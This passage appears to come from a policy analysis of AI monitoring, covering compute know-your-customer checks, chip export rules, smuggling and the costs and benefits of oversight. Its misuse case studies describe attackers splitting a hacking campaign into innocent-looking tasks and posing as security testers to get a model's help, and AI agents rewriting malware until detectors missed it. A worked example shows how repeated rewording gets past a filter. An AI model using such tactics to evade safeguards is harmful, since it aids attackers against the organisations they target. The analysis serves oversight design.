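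Egan and Heim relied on a new federal requirement for companies to disclose their owners, which they expected would make shell companies less useful. The government has since eliminated most of that reporting, according to Sanneh's *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (2026). A cloud company can still ask who owns a customer, but it has less to check the answer against. The Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, has also proposed changing how often banks must collect ownership information, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

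### Thousands of requests for an anonymous company

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls know-your-customer (KYC) checks for compute "a natural extension of its success in finance". One of the best tests of that success concerns shell companies, which exist mainly on paper but can hold bank accounts and own property. They have lawful uses, but a criminal can use one to move money without giving his own name. International standards therefore require the firms that set up companies to identify their customers.

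Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether the firms do this. In *Global Shell Games*, they describe sending more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for a company nobody could trace to its owner. Sharman writes on the Global Anticorruption Blog (2014) that the team invented 21 customers, some seemingly harmless and others resembling corrupt officials or people who finance terrorism.

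Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. A criminal needs only one careless firm, and if each reply had a 22% chance of coming from a firm that wanted no documents, ten replies would give him a 92% chance of finding at least one. Some firms might have asked for documents later, before completing the sale, so these figures may overstate how easy it was to get an anonymous company.

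The researchers also varied the emails at random. Telling firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that compliance fell when the customer offered to pay extra. When the customer looked like a corruption risk, fewer firms replied, but fewer also complied with the rules. The lower reply rate is somewhat reassuring, because a firm that doesn't reply doesn't sell the customer a company.

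*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) found that firms in OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy, complied with the standards less often than firms in developing countries or tax havens. Firms in tax havens also responded to mentions of international law. One plausible reason is that foreign governments had pressed tax havens to enforce the standards, so firms there had more reason to think someone might check.

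This fits the deterrence model described earlier. An email that mentions a penalty doesn't change the firm's chance of getting caught, and a premium makes breaking the rules more profitable. A cloud company that faced no inspections would have similar incentives, especially if a suspicious customer wanted to spend $50 million.

### How much criminal money do the rules stop?

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011) that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of laundered criminal money, and probably around 0.2%. The figure is uncertain because nobody can measure criminal income directly, but the true share would have to be fifty times 0.2% to reach 10%. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide.

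Seizure totals, like arrest counts, leave out any deterrent effect. If identity checks persuade a drug dealer to keep his cash under the floor, or to give up the trade, there is nothing to seize. The rules also produce records that help with tax and fraud cases. Still, a system that caught a large share of the money passing through banks would probably seize more than 0.2% of it.

American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim describe how regulators left the reporting requirements unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers also began to split their deposits into smaller amounts to stay below the threshold.

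Banks now send more reports than officials can use. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The 2024 federal budget that Egan and Heim cite provided for 350 FinCEN staff, about one for every 13,000 reports, though other agencies read them too. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of their reports. Investigators can search the database without contacting the bank, so they probably used a larger share.

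The economist Előd Takáts explains the excess in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. A bank that fails to report a criminal may have to pay a heavy fine, while a pointless report costs it little. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports almost everyone, and the authorities can no longer tell which customers it really suspects. Heavier penalties can therefore make the reports less useful. A small fee for each report would tend to reduce needless reports, as would limiting reports to specific warning signs, which is roughly what Egan and Heim propose.

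Compute providers would have an easier task than banks, because they would have far fewer customers to check, and those customers normally negotiate with a sales team first. A shell company could still hide who is paying for the chips, even if its registration papers are genuine.

### What AI companies have caught

Usage monitoring covers far more people than compute KYC would, and most of its published results come from the AI companies that do the monitoring. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the usual sequence. Software, staff or outside partners detect suspicious activity. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and identify them if they can, and the company bans the accounts.

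In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected what it described that November as a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign. The attackers used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. They split the attack into tasks that looked innocent and told the model that they worked for a security company testing its client's defences. Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Monitoring probably cut the campaign short, but it didn't prevent the first break-ins.

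Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They stole API keys, which are codes that let software use a paid AI account, from several victims. An attacker then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Before Anthropic disrupted the group's activity, its members had taken more than a terabyte of data from one technology company alone.

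Another operation had links to Russian intelligence. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took emails from at least eight. They also copied over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency and spent several days reverse-engineering stolen software from a drone's vision system. When security products detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until the products no longer detected it.

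In all three cases, monitoring stopped the operation only after some of the harm had occurred. Attackers now move quickly. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, they went from a single stolen code to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning can't prevent that attack but may help protect later targets.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they provide little evidence of how often monitoring works. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to examine. Even a full count of bans would not show how many attackers Anthropic missed. A banned user may also return through another account or switch to a model that nobody monitors.

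### Blocking a request or reviewing the log

Automatic blocking happens while the user waits. A classifier, usually a smaller AI model, checks the request, or the answer as the main model writes it, and stops the exchange if it looks dangerous. This is the clearest case of interruption, because the user gets nothing. Log review happens later and can draw on weeks of activity, so it is better at recognising a plan spread over hundreds of harmless-looking requests. Checks that look at one request at a time can miss such a plan, and the spies of September 2025 relied on this.

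A provider can also block a request on fairly weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence to ban a user or report them to the police. If a service receives 100 million harmless requests a day and wrongly blocks one in a thousand, 100,000 requests fail, which is annoying, but most users can rephrase or do without. Banning or reporting the users behind those 100,000 requests would be far worse.

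Blocking works badly by itself because attackers can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, and each new wording has a separate 5% chance of getting through. Someone who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of success:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If the provider closes the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to 14%. Real attempts are not independent, because a user learns from each refusal, and a user who loses an account may open another. The provider can count a user's failed attempts only if it logs blocked requests.

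### A hundred malicious accounts in a million

Log review has the same problem as the power meters described earlier, because nearly all the users it covers are innocent. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Malicious | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
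| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

Of the 10,089 flagged accounts, 90 are malicious, or about one in 112. If a person needed half an hour to examine each account, the whole list would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

A more sensitive detector would hardly help. If it caught all 100 malicious accounts at the same false-alarm rate, the malicious share of flagged accounts would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. To make half the flagged accounts malicious, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%, or one innocent account in 11,000.

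A second test is usually more practical. Suppose a slower, more careful AI model re-examined the 10,089 flagged accounts and was as accurate as the first detector. It would still flag 81 malicious accounts and about 100 innocent ones, so nearly half of the flagged accounts would be malicious. A small team could review these 181 accounts in a few weeks. But the second test would miss nine malicious accounts that the first detector had caught.

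This calculation optimistically assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A security researcher who breaks into systems with their owners' permission sends much the same requests as a criminal, and the log doesn't show that permission, so both tests would probably flag the researcher.

### Access for people who show who they are

Some AI companies now try to establish that fact in advance. In a verified-access programme, the ordinary version of a model refuses risky work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and people with a legitimate need can apply for a version that refuses less.

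Anthropic uses this approach with its newest models. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two share the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar programme for the life sciences. Approved researchers get detailed answers that could be used for both medicine and weapons, but the model still refuses to help make a weapon.

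The spies who used Claude in September 2025 only had to tell it that they worked for a security company. Under a verified-access programme, they would have had to convince the provider of this with documents and a traceable organisation before they got the less restricted model.

Verification also makes monitoring easier because there are fewer users to watch. Suppose 2,000 organisations apply, and ten are fronts for criminals. If the provider rejects 80% of the fronts and 5% of the honest applicants, it admits about 1,890 honest organisations and two fronts. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would then flag about 19 innocent organisations instead of 9,999 accounts, and the provider could phone each one.

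Anthropic says in its 2026 misuse report that all the malicious cyber activity it found involved its models other than Fable and Mythos. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because attackers may have preferred models that were cheaper or had fewer safeguards.

Identity checks do not stop a thief who uses a verified customer's account. The API key that the ShinyHunters affiliate used for three weeks belonged to a real company, which would have passed any document check. Providers can reduce this risk by restricting access to particular devices or networks and by asking the customer to confirm unusual activity. Front companies are harder to deal with. The shell-company experiment found that a criminal can often buy a genuine company without proving their identity, so the provider has to examine an applicant's work and staff as well as its registration.

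Much of the harm from identity checks falls on honest applicants who fail them. In the example above, about 100 organisations would lose access to a tool that might help them find weaknesses before criminals do. Independent researchers and small hospitals are more likely than large companies to lack the right paperwork, and the criminals attacking them may not need Mythos to succeed.

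## Where does AI activity go when one route is watched?

Developers who lose access to large numbers of advanced chips can usually find a substitute, but it may take them months. People who misuse finished models can switch to an open-weight model or a resold account within hours. In the best-documented case, Chinese AI companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips rented them in other countries. The United States took about four years to restrict those rentals.

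### Seven substitutes

AI activity, like crime, moves away from a watched route more when the alternatives are close substitutes. The table rates seven alternatives to a monitored or restricted route. The ratings are judgements, and most of the evidence for them comes from China.

| Substitute | Extra cost | Delay | Lost capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from a data centre abroad | Little, where it is legal | Weeks | None, since the chips are the same |
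| Smuggled chips | A mark-up, and the risk of prosecution | Weeks to months | Little, though the maker won't repair them |
| Domestic chips | High | Years, to expand production | Slower chips and less mature software |
| Smaller or more efficient training | Mostly researchers' time | Months | Some, but less each year |
| Copying a stronger model's outputs | Low | Months, or longer if the provider resists | The copy usually trails the original |
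| Open-weight models | Low | Hours or days | Some months behind the best closed models |
| Fraudulent or resold accounts | Low | Hours | None, until the provider closes the account |

Foreign data centres, smuggled chips and domestic chips all give a developer more computing power. Efficient training and copying reduce how much it needs. Open-weight models and resold accounts matter most to people who want to use a model rather than train one.

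### Renting the chips they could not buy

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In November 2023 it also began requiring a licence for sales to the foreign offices of Chinese companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restated that requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

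Neither step covered renting chips, which the bureau still did not count as an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, it had reaffirmed that position in 2014. A Chinese company that needed a licence to buy a thousand chips for its Singapore office could therefore rent a thousand of the same chips from a Malaysian data centre and use them from Beijing.

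Rental was almost a perfect substitute, because the customer got the same chips and paid a market price. An index of rental prices put Nvidia's B300 at $7.72 an hour in late October, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, renting 10,000 of them for 90 days would cost about $167 million, whether the customer was Chinese or American.

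Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that the US government had mostly chosen this system, and had good reasons to, because it kept Chinese companies dependent on American technology and kept the chips in buildings where a supplier could switch them off.

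US officials became more worried after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026, officials were mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. The new rule followed three months later.

Chinese companies' renting of computing power abroad looks like displacement from buying to renting, although nobody knows how much they would have rented without the export controls. Renting is common among American developers too, and some of the Malaysian data centres would probably have had Chinese customers anyway.

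### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extends the licence requirement to chips that Chinese companies would use remotely. In it, the Bureau promises to consider each application case by case.

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, which gives the number of chips mentioned earlier:

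12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so its threshold is also about 760 chips. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which lowers the threshold to about 330. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be about 130 times the threshold.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Without the rule on linked centres, an operator could put 700 H100s in each of 20 buildings and call them separate. A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of 20 unconnected companies, but training one model on all of them would require connecting the sites. That might make the sites count as linked, and the slow connections between them would delay the training.

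A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" that the chips will serve such customers. Under US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a seller deliberately avoids finding out. But a seller that asked questions and was fooled by a convincing shell company probably wouldn't have had knowledge, so the rule has the same weakness as other identity checks.

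The licence requirement also continues after the sale. If a data centre bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that already had such customers must get one by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions.

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. These reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and the department says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

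These powers should make it harder for the trade to move to another country. If a Malaysian data centre turned away a Chinese customer and a data centre in a sixth country accepted them, the second data centre's supplier would still need a licence, provided the supplier knew about the customer.

### What the rule leaves open

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. The chips that run these systems can also train a language model, so an inspector would have to find out what the chips were being used for.

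Chinese companies can also build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Oddly, the rule doesn't apply even in the country that wrote it. But American authorities could inspect such a site, or order it to cut off a customer, more easily than they could in Malaysia.

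AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's findings, reports another possible response: Chinese companies would train their models at home and run them overseas. That would use their scarce domestic supply of chips for training, which most needs many chips in one place. Large overseas services could still cross the threshold, because the rule covers running models as well as training them.

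Suppliers have reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for some projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the firm's total for cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule is $12.58 billion.

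All of this happened well before the February deadline, which suggests that the threat of punishment works on chip makers, server companies and banks. They have a lot to lose and little reason to risk it for one group of customers. But we can't tell from the cancelled contracts how much computing power Chinese developers lost. Some will have found another supplier, and investors may have dropped some of the projects anyway when AI shares fell in the autumn.

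### How many chips do smugglers move?

Smuggling is a worse substitute than rental, but it happens on a large scale. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate.

The newest estimate is much larger. Nanos and colleagues say their data show that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total ended up in China. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to a million chips. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, since CNAS covered a single year and the newer total probably covers several.

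The new estimate relies partly on trade statistics. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it sends its exports. A server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia to China therefore counts as Taiwanese in Chinese figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwanese ones. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China.

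Ordinary servers can legally take the same route, so that mismatch is not itself evidence of smuggling. The price is a stronger clue, because servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight AI chips, that would be 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips.

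I would treat the 1.5 gigawatts as a serious estimate but not a count. Much of the data behind it is private, and SemiAnalysis sells that data to subscribers. The firm also believes the largest source of diverted chips is re-export from the United States, which licences for five other countries would do little to stop.

Rental and smuggling can overlap. According to Johnson, for example, Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. A seller who sees only an order from a data centre company in Singapore can't easily tell whether the chips will stay there for rental or be smuggled out.

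Even the lower estimates matter for monitoring large training runs. A developer with 75,000 H100s, a tenth of 750,000, could perform 10^26 operations in about 15 days at peak speed. But smuggled chips arrive in batches and go to many buyers, so few developers could acquire that many.

### Chinese chips and more efficient training

China also makes its own AI chips. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), a blog post that draws on CNAS analysis, estimates China's 2026 output at roughly the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. A developer with a tenth of these could perform 10^26 operations in about a month at peak speed. Real performance would be lower, because the conversion to H200s leaves out how well thousands of chips work together.

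Chinese factories can produce only so many chips, and a company that needs more this year can't wait for a new factory. American policy also has a large effect on supply. Since January, exporters have been able to apply to sell China some chips with a TPP below 21,000, including the H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. CNAS calculated that 850,000 H200s would be about twice China's domestic output for the year, and enough to train models as good as the best American ones.

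A developer can also make do with less compute. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for training every nine months, as in the research on thresholds mentioned at the start, a company left with a quarter of its planned compute could train the same model about 18 months later. But its competitors could use the same algorithms, so it would still be behind them.

GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Z.AI released on 23 November, shows how this might work. It is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The Business Times reports Z.AI's claim that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. At the time of the release, a much larger model, GLM-5.5, was still behind schedule.

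### Copying a stronger model

Distillation means training a model on a more capable model's answers. A developer can use those answers in place of some of its own expensive research and training. The developer needs enough access to ask the stronger model a very large number of questions, but doesn't need the model's parameters.

Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers as a substitute for using more compute, and usage monitoring can affect this practice. A cloud company that checks a developer's chip use may see nothing unusual about the smaller training run, while the provider of the stronger model can notice accounts that collect answers on an unusual scale. The developer may then turn to false names or resellers.

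OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to prevent distillation, apparently with some success. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but delayed it, partly because safeguards were becoming more effective, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times' source. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* emphasises that restrictions on renting chips and on copying have arrived together. The combination matters more than either restriction alone, because a company that can't rent enough chips would normally rely more on copying, and one that can't copy would normally need more chips.

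### What losing foreign compute would cost Moonshot

The best evidence that substitutes slow a developer down comes from Moonshot. The company usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by The Business Times.

Moonshot is particularly exposed to US chip curbs because it rents the computing power for training and prefers overseas providers (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*). Its next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. A company with its own chips in China would probably lose less time.

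These are forecasts from unnamed people, and the rule has been in force for less than three weeks. Moonshot's staff may be too pessimistic about how quickly they could find chips at home, or they may have wanted an excuse for a delay that had other causes. Still, the company's preference for foreign providers supports the forecasts, because it would probably not choose them if domestic chips were as good and as easy to get.

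A six-month delay matters, but the company would still be training models, possibly on domestic or smuggled chips that no American supplier could stop it from using. Supporters of the rule can argue that Chinese companies were already using smuggled chips, and that slowing a developer gives everyone else more time. The United States has given up some control over how these companies train in return for slowing them down. Whether that was a good trade depends on whether it would ever have used that control.

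### How far behind are open-weight models?

Someone who only wants to use a capable model can avoid all these problems by downloading one. In December 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. Most of them come from Chinese companies, so restrictions on those companies may put open-weight models further behind. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

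The lag between open-weight and closed models varies by skill. An open-weight model may be close to the best closed model at writing software but a year behind at biology. For misuse, the lag that matters is the one in the particular dangerous skill, which an average across many tests would hide.

Suppose a closed model becomes good enough in January to find serious flaws in widely used software. If downloadable models lag closed ones by nine months, anyone could download a model with the same skill in October. Until then, nearly everyone using a model with that skill would be doing so through a service whose provider could watch them, refuse them or ask who they were. Software makers would have until October to fix the flaws, or until April if the lag were three months.

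Compute monitoring would do little once the model was available. A model with 750 billion parameters takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so ten H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it. It takes about 76 times as many to trigger the new American rule, and many smaller models need only one chip.

### Attackers on open models and resold accounts

Some attackers already use these routes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

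An illegal API reseller sells model access that it has stolen or isn't allowed to resell. The provider can still read the requests, but they come from the reseller's account or a victim's, so it doesn't see who is behind them. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, the provider receives no requests at all.

The agency also found that the attackers were exploiting well-known weaknesses. Attackers who do this have little need for the newest model, so an open-weight model is a close substitute. An attacker trying to discover a new flaw would lose more by switching to one.

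The warning is evidence that misuse occurs where monitoring is weak, but it doesn't prove that monitoring pushed it there. The agency published no count of attackers who moved after a provider banned them. Many may have started with open models because they were cheap. Total attacks were also rising, so new attackers could account for much of what the agency saw. The British card fraud figures, which cover losses by type over several years, are much better evidence of displacement than anything yet available for AI misuse.

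Better evidence would require providers to track what users do after a ban. They could share signs that a banned user had opened an account with another provider, but nobody could tell whether that user had switched to running an open-weight model at home.

### Which activities move easily?

Training the most capable models is like street crime in that it is hard to move elsewhere. The developer needs thousands of chips, the power to run them and engineers who can make them work together, and the alternatives are worse. Moonshot's expected delay of six months or more per release is like a thief having to cross town to a car park with less to steal. A developer with so much money at stake will usually move anyway, so restrictions are more likely to slow it than to stop it.

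Ordinary misuse of finished models resembles online fraud. Suppose a criminal who expects $50,000 from an extortion scheme has his AI account banned. If he could still make $45,000 using an open-weight model that takes $200 and a day's work to set up, the ban has barely affected him. It might still deter someone who was only curious, just as occasional customers tended to stop buying after a darknet market closed.

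Training a small model or adapting an open-weight one is also closer to online fraud in how easily it can move, because a few rented chips may be enough and many companies rent them out. Distillation is in between, because a developer can open new accounts quickly but needs so many of the model's answers that a watchful provider has a good chance of noticing.

Misuse that depends on the newest AI abilities is harder to move to another route while no open-weight model has them. In that respect it resembles street crime. Once someone releases a comparable open-weight model, it becomes more like online fraud, which is easier to move.

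Large-scale chip rental may be moving in the opposite direction. Until November, a Chinese company could switch foreign suppliers very easily, much as a darknet customer changes markets. Now each new supplier must get a licence or risk losing access to American chips. Renting will stay difficult only if suppliers continue to believe that the United States will enforce the rule, and the February deadline will be the first real test of that.

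## How much would monitoring reduce the risk, and which designs do best?

Monitoring could remove between about 1% and more than half of the risk from dangerous AI, depending on the assumptions. The reduction usually depends most on whether someone can stop what the monitoring finds, but where people can easily switch to an unmonitored route, that displacement matters more. Even a 1% reduction could be worth its price if the risk is large, but a badly designed scheme might achieve nothing, as happened with some camera programmes.

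### A simple estimate

Nobody can count the AI disasters that monitoring has prevented, so an estimate has to be built up from its parts:

Net reduction = s × d × (1 − m × h)

Risk here means expected harm, which is the chance of each outcome multiplied by the damage it would do. A share *s* of the risk passes through watched routes, and monitoring deters or interrupts a share *d* of that portion. Of the activity it stops, a share *m* moves elsewhere and does *h* times the original harm.

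Suppose the total risk is 100 units and watched routes carry 60 of them. Monitoring stops 40% of those, or 24 units. Half of what it stops moves elsewhere and does half the harm there, which adds back 6 units. The net reduction is 18% of the total risk. The table shows this case and two others, all illustrative.

| Illustrative case | s | d | m | h | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18% |
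| Low | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.9 | about 1% |
| High | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 57% |

The low case resembles ordinary misuse of finished models. Much of the risk there comes from open-weight models, which no provider can monitor and which a banned user can switch to within a day. The low case's *d* of 0.15 is the share of logged projects on which the hypothetical AI provider described earlier took action. The high case is closer to an international agreement on very large training runs, where nearly every big cluster is monitored and officials can shut a run down.

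The inputs have to measure risk, not the number of people or companies. Suppose nine careful companies together account for 10% of the risk and one reckless company accounts for the other 90%. A scheme that stops the nine careful companies but misses the reckless one would change the behaviour of 90% of companies, but its *d* would be only 0.1.

Monitoring can also increase the risk. If a developer moves from a country with safety rules to one with none, *h* could be above 1. With *m* at 0.8, any *h* above 1.25 would make the net reduction negative. Heim and colleagues want many countries to adopt their scheme together, partly to keep AI work from moving to places with weaker oversight.

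### Which input matters most?

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time to its value in the low or high case.

| Input changed | Net reduction with the low-case value | Net reduction with the high-case value |
|---|---|---|
| s, share on watched routes | 9% | 27% |
| d, share stopped | 7% | 32% |
| m, share that moves | 14% | 22% |
| h, harm after moving | 13% | 18% (unchanged) |

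The share stopped makes the biggest difference here, mainly because it varies more between the cases than the other inputs do. Increasing either *s* or *d* by 10% always raises the net reduction by 10%.

By contrast, the gain from reducing displacement depends on the case. Cutting *m* by a tenth improves the result by only 3% in the middle case, but by 26% in the low case. When *m* × *h* is above 0.5, a regulator gains more from cutting *m* by a tenth than from catching 10% more of what it already watches.

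The inputs also affect each other, which the formula doesn't account for. Stricter checks at one cloud company would raise *d* there, but might lead more customers to leave, which would raise *m*.

### What a small reduction is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

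The same arithmetic works for monitoring. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next decade. In the low case, monitoring would cut that risk by about 1.3%, which removes roughly one chance in 8,000 of everyone dying. That reduction is worth about $1,260 to each American, or about $43 billion a year for ten years across 340 million people. In the middle case, it would be worth about $600 billion a year. Jones lowers the value of a life by about a third because the deaths would come years from now, but even with that discount, the low case would justify a large budget.

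The low estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, though. If everyone whom monitoring stopped did the same harm elsewhere, the benefit would be zero. The benefit is also proportional to the original risk, so if the chance of disaster were 0.1%, the estimate would fall from $43 billion to $4.3 billion.

Jones finds the same weakness in his own model. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk and how much spending could reduce it. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. His model covers all efforts to reduce the risk, so monitoring would also have to do more good per dollar than safety research or better defences.

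### Camera programmes that repaid their cost

The Urban Institute compared costs and benefits in its 2011 evaluation of cameras in three American cities. The benefits included savings for police, courts and prisons, as well as the losses and suffering that victims avoided.

| City | Monthly cost | Monthly benefit | Saved per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, two neighbourhoods | $190,000 | $815,000 | $4.30 |
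| Baltimore | $224,000 | $334,000 | about $1.50 |
| Washington | not calculated | no measurable effect on crime | not calculated |

All of Chicago's benefit came from one neighbourhood, Humboldt Park, where the cameras probably cut crime by nearly 12%. Crime didn't change in West Garfield Park, even though that neighbourhood was in the same police district. It had fewer cameras per square mile, and residents believed police weren't watching the cameras consistently.

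Baltimore's result is less certain. Most of its cameras were downtown, and CrimeSolutions notes that the researchers could not find a comparable area without cameras, so they relied on the change over time. If a third of the estimated benefit had some other cause, the programme would only have broken even. The programme returned $1.06 per dollar spent, counting only savings to government budgets.

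Munyo and Rossi estimate that Montevideo's cameras cost $830 per prevented offence, and compare this with an average cost to Uruguay of $4,200 per offence. But they get the $4,200 by dividing the country's spending on security and crime prevention by the number of offences. Much of that spending would continue if there were 420 fewer offences a year, so the true saving per prevented offence is probably smaller.

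English schemes did worse. Gaffney and colleagues report results that varied widely and a low average return, partly because cameras do most to prevent car theft, which does fairly little financial damage. By contrast, AI monitoring aims to prevent harm that could be enormous, but nobody knows how much of that harm it would prevent.

Adding a response to what existing cameras show can be a much better investment than buying a whole system. The Newark patrols described earlier were highly cost-effective for a police force that already had cameras, but much less so once the cost of the cameras was included. AI companies and cloud providers are like a city that already has cameras, because they already keep many of the records that monitoring needs.

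### What AI monitoring would cost

The equipment may cost less than the rest of a monitoring system. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank report, also gives the earlier figure of under $1 million for several years of location checks. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, calls the cost of a system "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention.

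Chip companies have objected more strongly. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the report.

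Nvidia may worry more about lost sales than about engineering costs. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the company fears that tracking would make overseas customers trust it less. Losing that trust would hurt Nvidia even if the software were free, and it could also raise *m* by encouraging those customers to buy Chinese chips.

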